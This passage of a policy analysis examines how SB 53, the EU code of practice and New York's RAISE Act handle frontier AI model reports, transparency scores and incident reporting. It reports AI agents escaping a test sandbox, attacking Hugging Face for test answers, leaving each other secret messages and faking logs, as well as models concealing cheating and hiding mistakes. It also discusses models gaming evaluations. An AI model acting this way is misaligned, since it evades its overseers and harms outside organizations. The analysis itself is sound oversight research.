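The AI Office may have too few staff to make use of the data it has. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned of this in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called the Office's staff exceptional but "not many", and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission also could not formally demand information or access to a model for the first year. It therefore depended largely on what signatories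 chose to send.

Under the code, xAI owes a Model Report, but Meta, which did not sign, does not.

### Releases before and after SB 53

The table below is incomplete. Only the last two rows date from after SB 53 took effect. The table includes no 2026 models from Google, Meta or Anthropic, so it cannot show whether those companies published on time under the law.

| Model | Release | Public report | Contents or basis |
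|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Three weeks late | Six pages, with a longer report in June |
| Meta, Llama 4 | April 2025 | Model card | About as short as Google's |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | System card | Results on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
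| xAI, Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Six weeks late | Cited xAI's voluntary framework |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | Card dated 19 September | Published before SB 53 became law |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Card dated 17 November | Testing "largely similar" to Grok 4's |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | System card | High in cybersecurity as a precaution; proxy tests of autonomy |
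| xAI, Grok 4.20 | 2026 | Card dated 7 April | Assessed under the framework that xAI wrote for SB 53 |

xAI produced a card for each of its later models in the table, a habit that began before SB 53 became law. The date on the Grok 4.20 card does not by itself tell us whether people outside xAI were already using the model.

Meeting the deadline is also the easier half of the duty, and a company can publish every report on time while telling readers little about what its models can do. Experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel gave xAI a D- for risk assessment in July 2026. The institute said the company's evaluations had "gaping holes" and pointed to the lack of any data on whether its models could automate AI research. SB 53 doesn't require xAI to test for this or to report on a test it hasn't run.

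OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex had enough detail for The Midas Project to compare it with the company's framework and allege a violation. But OpenAI already published cards for its leading models before SB 53, so the publication of this one is weak evidence that the law had an effect.

The expert grades provide some indirect evidence about the other companies. The panel's risk-assessment grade covers the tests a company ran on its current flagship models and excludes promises. The information-sharing grade covers a wider range of disclosures and public policy positions.

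| Developer | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ to C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C+ to C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C to C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D to D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D to F |

Meta improved slightly overall. The institute credited it with a fuller framework and with bounties for people who find flaws related to catastrophic risk, but neither is a model report. Its grade for risk assessment stayed well below the three leaders' grades. If SB 53 had brought the laggards' testing up to the leaders' level, Meta and xAI should both have been closer to a C+ by June 2026, when the evidence for these grades ends. Five months is a short time, though, and the institute added two indicators to this edition, on current harms and military use, which affect the overall grades.

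### What the reports reveal about outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can catch weak tests or optimistic readings of the results. SB 53 requires large developers to state how much such evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by stating that none were. The Act does not require developers to name the evaluators, describe their access or publish their findings.

xAI's answers to a survey illustrate how little such a statement can convey. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI replied that it had commissioned external safety tests and had released the same version of the model that the evaluators tested last. It had offered a version without safety training or filters, and the longest tests ran for more than five weeks. These are good conditions by the standards of the field. But xAI did not name the evaluators,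 and it allowed them to publish only after company review or possible redaction. Without a name or a published result, an outsider cannot tell whether the evaluators were competent or what they found.

The institute's panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July 2026, partly because the company worked with a range of outside testers. The panel also credited Anthropic for committing to third-party audits in its framework.

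The EU code could lead independent evaluators to publish more findings, even though Model Reports stay confidential. After releasing a model, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of these evaluators free access to the model's most capable version. They must also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where it exists, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The signatory must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the code's rules of conduct. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

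This would be better than a sentence in a system card because the evaluators could publish their findings. But a signatory decides what number is adequate, at least until the AI Office objects, and is exempt from the duty for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The 30-day limit applies to testing after release, so it would not have changed the terms that xAI described for testing before release.

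### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measure of how much AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the latest edition.

The researchers award one point for each of 100 disclosures. Thirty-four concern what went into a model, such as training data, computing power and labour. Thirty concern the model and its release, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its use and effects afterwards. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record,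 which raised the average score by almost ten points.

AIgazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops* lists the individual scores, which Wan and colleagues show in a chart.

| Developer | Model scored | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Up |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Up |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
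| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | -5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | -6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | -2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | -14 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 32 | New |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | -29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | New |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | -37 |
| Midjourney | V7 | 14 | New |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | New |

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition. The researchers scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, before any of the three laws applied, although they published the results in December 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53 and the EU duties had begun. The scores are therefore a baseline, and they support the view that disclosure was getting worse before the laws took effect.

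It is hard to tell from the 17-point fall in the average score how much less transparent companies became. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and deliberately made several stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for clearly describing any few capabilities, but now has to list those it specifically trained for. Four newly added companies account for about half of the fall, since the average would have been 49 without them. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. A company that puts less effort into answering will usually score lower, even if it still publishes everything it did before.

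Still, some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the computing power used for its flagship model and the energy use and carbon emissions of training it, but in 2025 it reported none of these.

Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than non-signatories. This is little evidence of the code's effect, because the scored models were released before the Commission published it in July 2025. More open companies may have been more willing to sign.

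A rise in a future edition would be almost as hard to interpret. Only about a dozen of the 100 indicators cover things that SB 53 requires large developers to disclose, such as risk thresholds, risk evaluations and the use of outside evaluators, so a company could comply fully and still score 20. The highest scores also went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which SB 53 probably affects least. The amount of computing that AI21 reported in 2024 was less than a hundredth of the law's threshold. All three companies sell mainly to other businesses, and their customers are a more likely reason for their openness than any frontier AI law.

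A more useful test would track particular indicators. The EU's Article 53 requires a public summary of training content, and training data is among the subjects companies disclosed least about. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for what went into their models. If the points for training data rose for models released after August 2025 while those for energy use or working conditions stayed flat, the EU rule would be a plausible cause. Similarly, SB 53 would be a plausible cause if scores on the risk evaluation indicators rose only among large frontier developers.

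Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a legal minimum might lead a company like xAI to improve, but the others would have no new reason to exceed it.

### Whether more reporting means better evidence

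Even companies that publish many test results often leave out the information readers need to judge those results. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on a test's questions can score well without the skill the test is supposed to measure. Companies also often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat their evaluations. SB 53's summaries do not fix this. The Model Report covers much of the missing method, but only the AI Office can read it.

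The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. A longer report on such a test would not make the test more reliable.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot provide the evidence that laws and other governance documents increasingly call for. These documents call for evidence that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective, a tendency to escape control or a catastrophic capability, but behavioural tests record what a model does when someone prompts it. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model that never had one, so a good result cannot rule the objective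 out, however many tests the company adds.

They compare the access that each of 21 laws, policies and other documents seems to assume with the access outside evaluators usually get. They judge that better access arrangements could close the gap for Article 55. They judge the gap wider for SB 53, because checking claims about catastrophic capability would take some access to a model's internal workings, which evaluators do not have at scale. They want legal texts to limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and companies to add evidence from inside the model, such as results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

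Seth and Sankarapu's logical point about concealed objectives seems right, but it applies less directly to SB 53 than they suggest. The Act requires a developer to summarize truthfully whatever it assessed, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. They acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law without meeting their standard, which concerns what an outsider could verify. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047, but SB 53 has penalties of its own.

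Their preferred evidence also has limits, and they accept that it is not yet mature enough to close the gap. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about ten false alarms for every real case. The probe could still help find answers to investigate, but it would not prove that a model was honest.

A company can add safeguards whenever its tests fail to rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests can show that such a capability is present. The EU code requires some of the same caution, since a signatory's safety margin must allow for tests that failed to draw out everything a model can do.

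This works only if the company is cautious about every capability that matters. OpenAI concluded that the same model lacked long-range autonomy, but the proxy tests in its system card could not settle whether that capability was absent.

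## Reports of safety incidents and the Hugging Face attack

Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, so SB 53 also requires developers to report safety incidents to the state. The legislature found that timely reports would let the government respond if threatening capabilities emerged in a frontier model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

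### What developers must report

AGORA's copy of the Act defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
2. harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury";
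4. outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", a frontier model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The conditions on harm narrow the list considerably, because only the fourth category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. One injury is enough for the first and third categories. The second requires harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the first category would not apply until someone was hurt as a result.

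A developer must report any of these events within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not add to the events that must be reported.

The report can be very short. The codified section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES has to review only developers' reports.

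### The attack on Hugging Face

While measuring how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They appear to have been looking for the test's answers. OpenAI described the models' actions as dangerous and said that no human had directed them.

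The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, quotes a Politico report that the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents (copies of the models, each working on a task) found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. There are no known injuries.

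### Whether it was a critical safety incident

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law and AI conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack. They rule out the first three categories because each requires actual harm of a kind that did not occur.

The first category would also require someone to have accessed or altered a frontier model's weights, but the models were trying to get test answers. The attack comes closer to the second category. Catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the attack involved both, but the damage was far below $1 billion. The third category does not apply, even if OpenAI lost control of the models, because no one was injured. At a legislative hearing in August, OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay,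 would not say whether the company had lost control, because the term has "technical and legal meanings" and the company had not finished its investigation.

That leaves the fourth category, which has three parts, all of which must be met.

**Deception.** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and public accounts at that point did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when METR published its investigation. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks much more like deceiving a developer's monitoring than escaping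 from a test environment does.

**The exception for evaluations.** The law's exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking against set targets. Arnold and Llerena read the exception in this narrow way, but KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If any evaluation were enough, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything a model did during testing.

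**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. The counterargument is that the clause concerns what an event reveals about risk, not the damage done. If a model can escape confinement and break into a well-known technology company over several days, that is some evidence that it could do worse to a hospital or a water company. Whether the increase is "material" depends on what OpenAI already knew about the models' abilities, which outsiders don't know.

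The attack probably met the second part and, given the faked logs, may well have met the first. Whether it met the third is open to reasonable dispute. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for not reporting it, though that case was weaker by September than in July.

### What Cal OES told the legislature

At a hearing of two California Assembly committees on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, who heads the homeland security division at Cal OES, testified that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53 (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He also said the state had learned of the recent incidents through voluntary public disclosure rather than through a reporting obligation.

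Snow did not specify which threshold he meant. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, replied by listing the law's computing and revenue thresholds, injury or death to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. Neither mentioned the deception category in that exchange, though it was the one category that might have covered the attack. The committees' background paper omits it too, summarizing the duty as reporting incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

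Cal OES maintained its position after METR published its findings. A spokesperson told Mission Local in September that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true but does not explain why this incident fell outside the fourth category. A court could still disagree with Cal OES, and the Attorney General has opened an investigation into the attack.

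Bauer-Kahan also asked Snow whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports. He answered that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but gave no number. No count appears to have been published since. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and so few companies train frontier models that even aggregated information might identify one of them. The first summary may therefore contain little more than the number of incidents, possibly zero.

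A count of zero reports could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition of a reportable incident excluded what did happen, or that developers failed to report. Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with SB 53. Snow said his office had begun briefing developers on their reporting duties after the summer's incidents and was still writing its procedures for handling a serious report.

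### How the facts became public

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help from OpenAI. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI announced on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, that the agents were its own. SB 53 would have allowed 15 days if the law had applied.

OpenAI also disclosed far more than the law would have required. It later gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to investigate how the agents behaved. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than a report under SB 53 would have been. A compulsory report would also have been exempt from California's public records law, so the public might never have seen it.

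But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. According to Mission Local, they could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that this left open what OpenAI had known and when.

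SB 53 does not require developers to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, unless they fit the fourth category. Snow testified that OpenAI had seen similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the attack and had not managed to correct it before they breached another company. If the law had required near-miss reports, the state might have learned of the problem in time to ask questions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons from nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats near misses as one of the main design choices for such a system.

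Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to report only after it has established that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased, even though a report is supposed to help the government find out those things. They would require reports of unexpected events that indicate advanced capabilities or a failure of security, whether or not anyone was harmed. Companies could report less urgent events later or at regular intervals, so that they could deal with the problem first. Arnold and Llerena would also give officials the power to investigate, since nobody can list in advance every question an incident will raise.

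Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The annual review that the Act assigns to the state's Department of Technology covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES can make rules on incident reporting only to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal scheme. The legislature would therefore have to pass a new act to widen the four categories of critical safety incident.

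### The same attack under the European and New York rules

The EU's rules come closer to covering the Hugging Face attack, but on the known facts it does not clearly fit the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition includes a person's death, serious harm to health, "serious harm to property or the environment", a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

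The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, adds another kind of event. Its timetable for initial reports to the AI Office has four deadlines, which run from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
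| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

An AI model's intrusion into another company's production systems fits the second row fairly naturally. That row does not require injury, deception or catastrophic risk, and a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough. OpenAI might argue that the breach was not "serious", a word the code does not define, or that duties meant for models on the market do not cover an attack by models under test. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, which weakens the second argument.

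If the code applied, OpenAI had to send the AI Office a first report by about 26 July, counting from its public announcement. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did so. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it does not name those authorities. The Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August, so OpenAI would have faced little immediate risk if it missed the deadline.

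New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. It did not yet apply in July, but it probably would have made no difference if it had. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same terms as California. A developer that concludes an event falls outside the four categories in California can conclude the same in New York, in which case the 72-hour deadline would not apply.

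If the fourth category applied, New York's reporting period could start earlier than California's, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it. OpenAI would then have had to explain when its staff first had grounds for such a belief about the July attack, a question the investigators had agreed not to pursue. New York's regulator can also make rules, so the state could require more than California does without new legislation.

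### Incidents at other developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 logs of past tests. It found three cases in which its Claude models had got into the systems of real organizations. A test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and Guru said the models believed they were still in an exercise.

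Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, so Anthropic disclosed the earliest incident more than three months after it happened. If the search began after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed the incidents at most about nine days after discovering them. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery. Even a much broader reporting duty would not have brought these cases to light sooner, because Anthropic did not know about them. Earlier disclosure would have required Anthropic to monitor its tests more closely.

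These cases also fit SB 53's fourth category less well than the Hugging Face attack does, because models acting on the assumption that they are following an exercise's rules are not obviously deceiving their developer. One of the models was not a frontier model, according to Guru. The Act encourages but does not require reports about non-frontier models.

Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards, and Snow told the hearing that it too involved unauthorized access to a real company's systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed their incidents months after they happened. KQED noted that Google DeepMind had announced nothing similar by the time of OpenAI's disclosure in July, but added that a company's silence doesn't mean nothing has happened. Snow did not mention Google in August.

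OpenAI was slower to disclose other incidents. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Reuters revealed this in early September and reported that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

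| Event | When it happened | When it became public | First made public by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file in order to cite it | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents share files over the public internet | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models enter three organizations' systems | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May 2026 | Early September 2026 | Reuters |
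| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |

The fastest disclosure in the table concerned the only attack that its victim had noticed and announced. When no outsider had reported an incident, disclosure took months. This pattern is what one would expect if publicity, rather than SB 53, drove disclosure.

The German case is also hard to classify under the European rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that the EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents does not fit neatly into either category.

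### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend the Act. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could defeat another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

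This was a change of position for OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, and which, according to The Next Web, did not support SB 53 until after he had signed it. On 3 August, after the attack but before OpenAI asked for new rules, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

The monitoring that OpenAI proposed might have caught Anthropic's three cases earlier and limited the attack on Hugging Face. But in the passage that Engadget quotes, OpenAI does not ask the state to change what developers must report. If legislators added only a duty to monitor, a developer could detect a repeat of the July attack, decide that it fell outside the four categories and not report it to Cal OES.

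SB 53 already covers some incidents involving unreleased models. Its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, and none of the four incident categories requires the model to be publicly available. A model early in training might fall outside the Act because its training has not yet used 10^26 operations. For a finished model still being tested, the main obstacle to coverage is the set of conditions about harm and catastrophic risk.

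OpenAI's definition of a serious incident was also narrow. It covers the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the takeover of the German wiki, unless the site held confidential information.

Critics suspected that the request served OpenAI's commercial interests. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, argued that the new duties would raise costs for "smaller upstarts" and protect established companies from competition. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, points out that OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, in a letter to Newsom opposing burdens on small companies. OpenAI wrote that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". It has also said that its own new safeguards caused great cost and delay.

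Kimura accepted that the rules might give OpenAI an advantage and still be necessary. His objection is also weaker against SB 53 than against a law that covered every developer. The Act applies to a startup only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, which very few can afford. Legislators could reduce the burden further by limiting the monitoring duty to large frontier developers. OpenAI could still have an advantage over companies just above the revenue threshold, and over any whose testing systems are less developed than its own.

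Another suspicion was that OpenAI was advertising. Pranav Dixit, a Business Insider journalist, noted that the company could present its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Calvin found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", given how it had behaved while the bill was pending. But he welcomed the request, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, and it helped for them to hear it from OpenAI.

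OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and no amendment appears to have passed. In September, Mission Local was still reporting on gaps in the law and calls to strengthen it. Senator Wiener told the site that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That month, OpenAI also called for federal legislation with "clear incident-reporting rules", among other requirements.

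### OpenAI's voluntary disclosure framework

After Reuters reported on the German wiki, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such behaviour. It published its own standards on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

Any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out the three tracks that a case can follow:

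| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure, with little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, possibly with notice to third parties | None |

The framework covers much more than SB 53. It does not require injury, large-scale damage or a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk, and its reports are public. Several of the first six reports would have been well below SB 53's threshold, including cases in which models hid mistakes from users or uploaded files without permission.

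One of the cases comes closer to requiring a report under SB 53. During training, an unreleased model passed on unauthorized instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. This was arguably a deceptive technique used against the developer, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. SB 53 would still require a report only if the case demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's framework allows the company to publish the case without deciding whether it did.

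The framework's weakness is that OpenAI decides what to publish. It can conclude that a case does not warrant disclosure, as it did with the wiki, and no authority can penalise it just for not disclosing. The deadlines are also loosest for the incidents outsiders most need to know about. An attack on another company would almost certainly need a larger investigation, and larger investigations have no target date. According to CNA, OpenAI cautioned that the six cases were not a full account of known incidents and did not reflect the full range of severity.

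OpenAI said it hoped other developers would adopt similar standards, and that it would work with them, outside researchers and regulators on more objective disclosure criteria. It was also developing ways to report incidents to the federal government. California could accept federal reports in place of state ones only under a federal law, regulation or guidance document at least substantially equivalent to SB 53, so a company's voluntary framework would not be enough.

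## Models used only inside the company, and employees who report danger

One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer makes it available to outsiders, and by then the developer's own staff may have used it for months. Before then, the law relies mainly on a confidential summary to the state and on employees who are willing to report danger.

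### Why internal use matters

A company can use a model internally before it has finished testing the model or added the safeguards planned for the customer release. The model may write the company's software, run experiments, or work on the systems that train and monitor other models. If it behaves deceptively, its access to these systems could help it weaken the controls meant to catch it. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) links SB 53's clause on models that circumvent oversight to growing concern about this risk.

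A company could also use a model it never sells to speed up AI development, perhaps to the point where AI fully automates AI research. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), says California will need to respond to this possibility, known as recursive self-improvement.

If a developer finishes a model in January, uses it to write most of the company's code, and releases it in July, its transparency report is due in July. If it never releases the model, no report is required. Lending the model to an outside laboratory for testing does not change this, because the Act does not count that as deployment. The developer's public framework must describe how it plans to handle risks from internal use, but outsiders cannot see the results of that plan.

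The EU code goes further, requiring signatories to test a model and assess its risks during development as well as before release. But they must submit a Model Report to the AI Office only before placing the model on the EU market, so a company that kept a model for its own use would not have to submit one.

### The confidential summary

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" it makes of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

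The requirement to summarize "any" assessment leaves a gap, because a developer that made none would have nothing to summarize. A company could not lawfully skip an assessment it had promised in its framework, but it could promise fewer assessments. OpenAI's framework covers internally used models only "in some cases", and xAI removed the passage on checking a model before wide internal use when it rewrote its framework in June.

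The Act also does not define internal use. If the term excludes testing, a developer could omit from its summary the risks of an evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The Act lists four items for an incident report but does not specify what a summary must contain.

Cal OES has fewer duties over these summaries than over incident reports:

| | Incident reports | Internal-use summaries |
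|---|---|---|
| Must Cal OES review them? | Yes, if a developer sent them | The Act does not require it |
| Does the Act expressly let Cal OES pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies? | Yes | No |
| Must Cal OES publish anonymized information about them each year? | It must send a report to the legislature and governor from 2027 | No |
| Can the public request them? | No | No |

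Cal OES must also limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal-use assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of that requirement among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason for withholding an account of how a model got past a company's monitoring, since an attacker could learn from it, but a poor one for withholding the number of summaries received or the names of the companies that sent them.

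Neither figure appears to be public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes a working portal through which developers can submit incident reports and summaries. A developer on the default schedule would have owed about three summaries by the end of September 2026, if it had assessments to summarize. Outsiders cannot tell whether any company sent them, how long they were, or whether an official questioned them.

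Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so it is uncertain which companies owe a summary. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* stated that OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer in late January 2026. By then, Anthropic and xAI had written frameworks to comply with the Act, which suggests that they expected it to cover them too.

The public knows about internal use mostly from the companies' own publications. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, commits it to producing risk reports. After the July attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Outsiders could not have learned of this specific weakness in its oversight from a confidential filing.

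SB 53 could have prompted some of the assessments behind such publications, but it did not require companies to publish them. Public reports on internal use are therefore weak evidence that this duty had an effect. The direct evidence is in Cal OES's files.

California may eventually require more. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations for independent safety testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. If adopted, the recommendations would give someone outside the company a reason to examine a model before its release.

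### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

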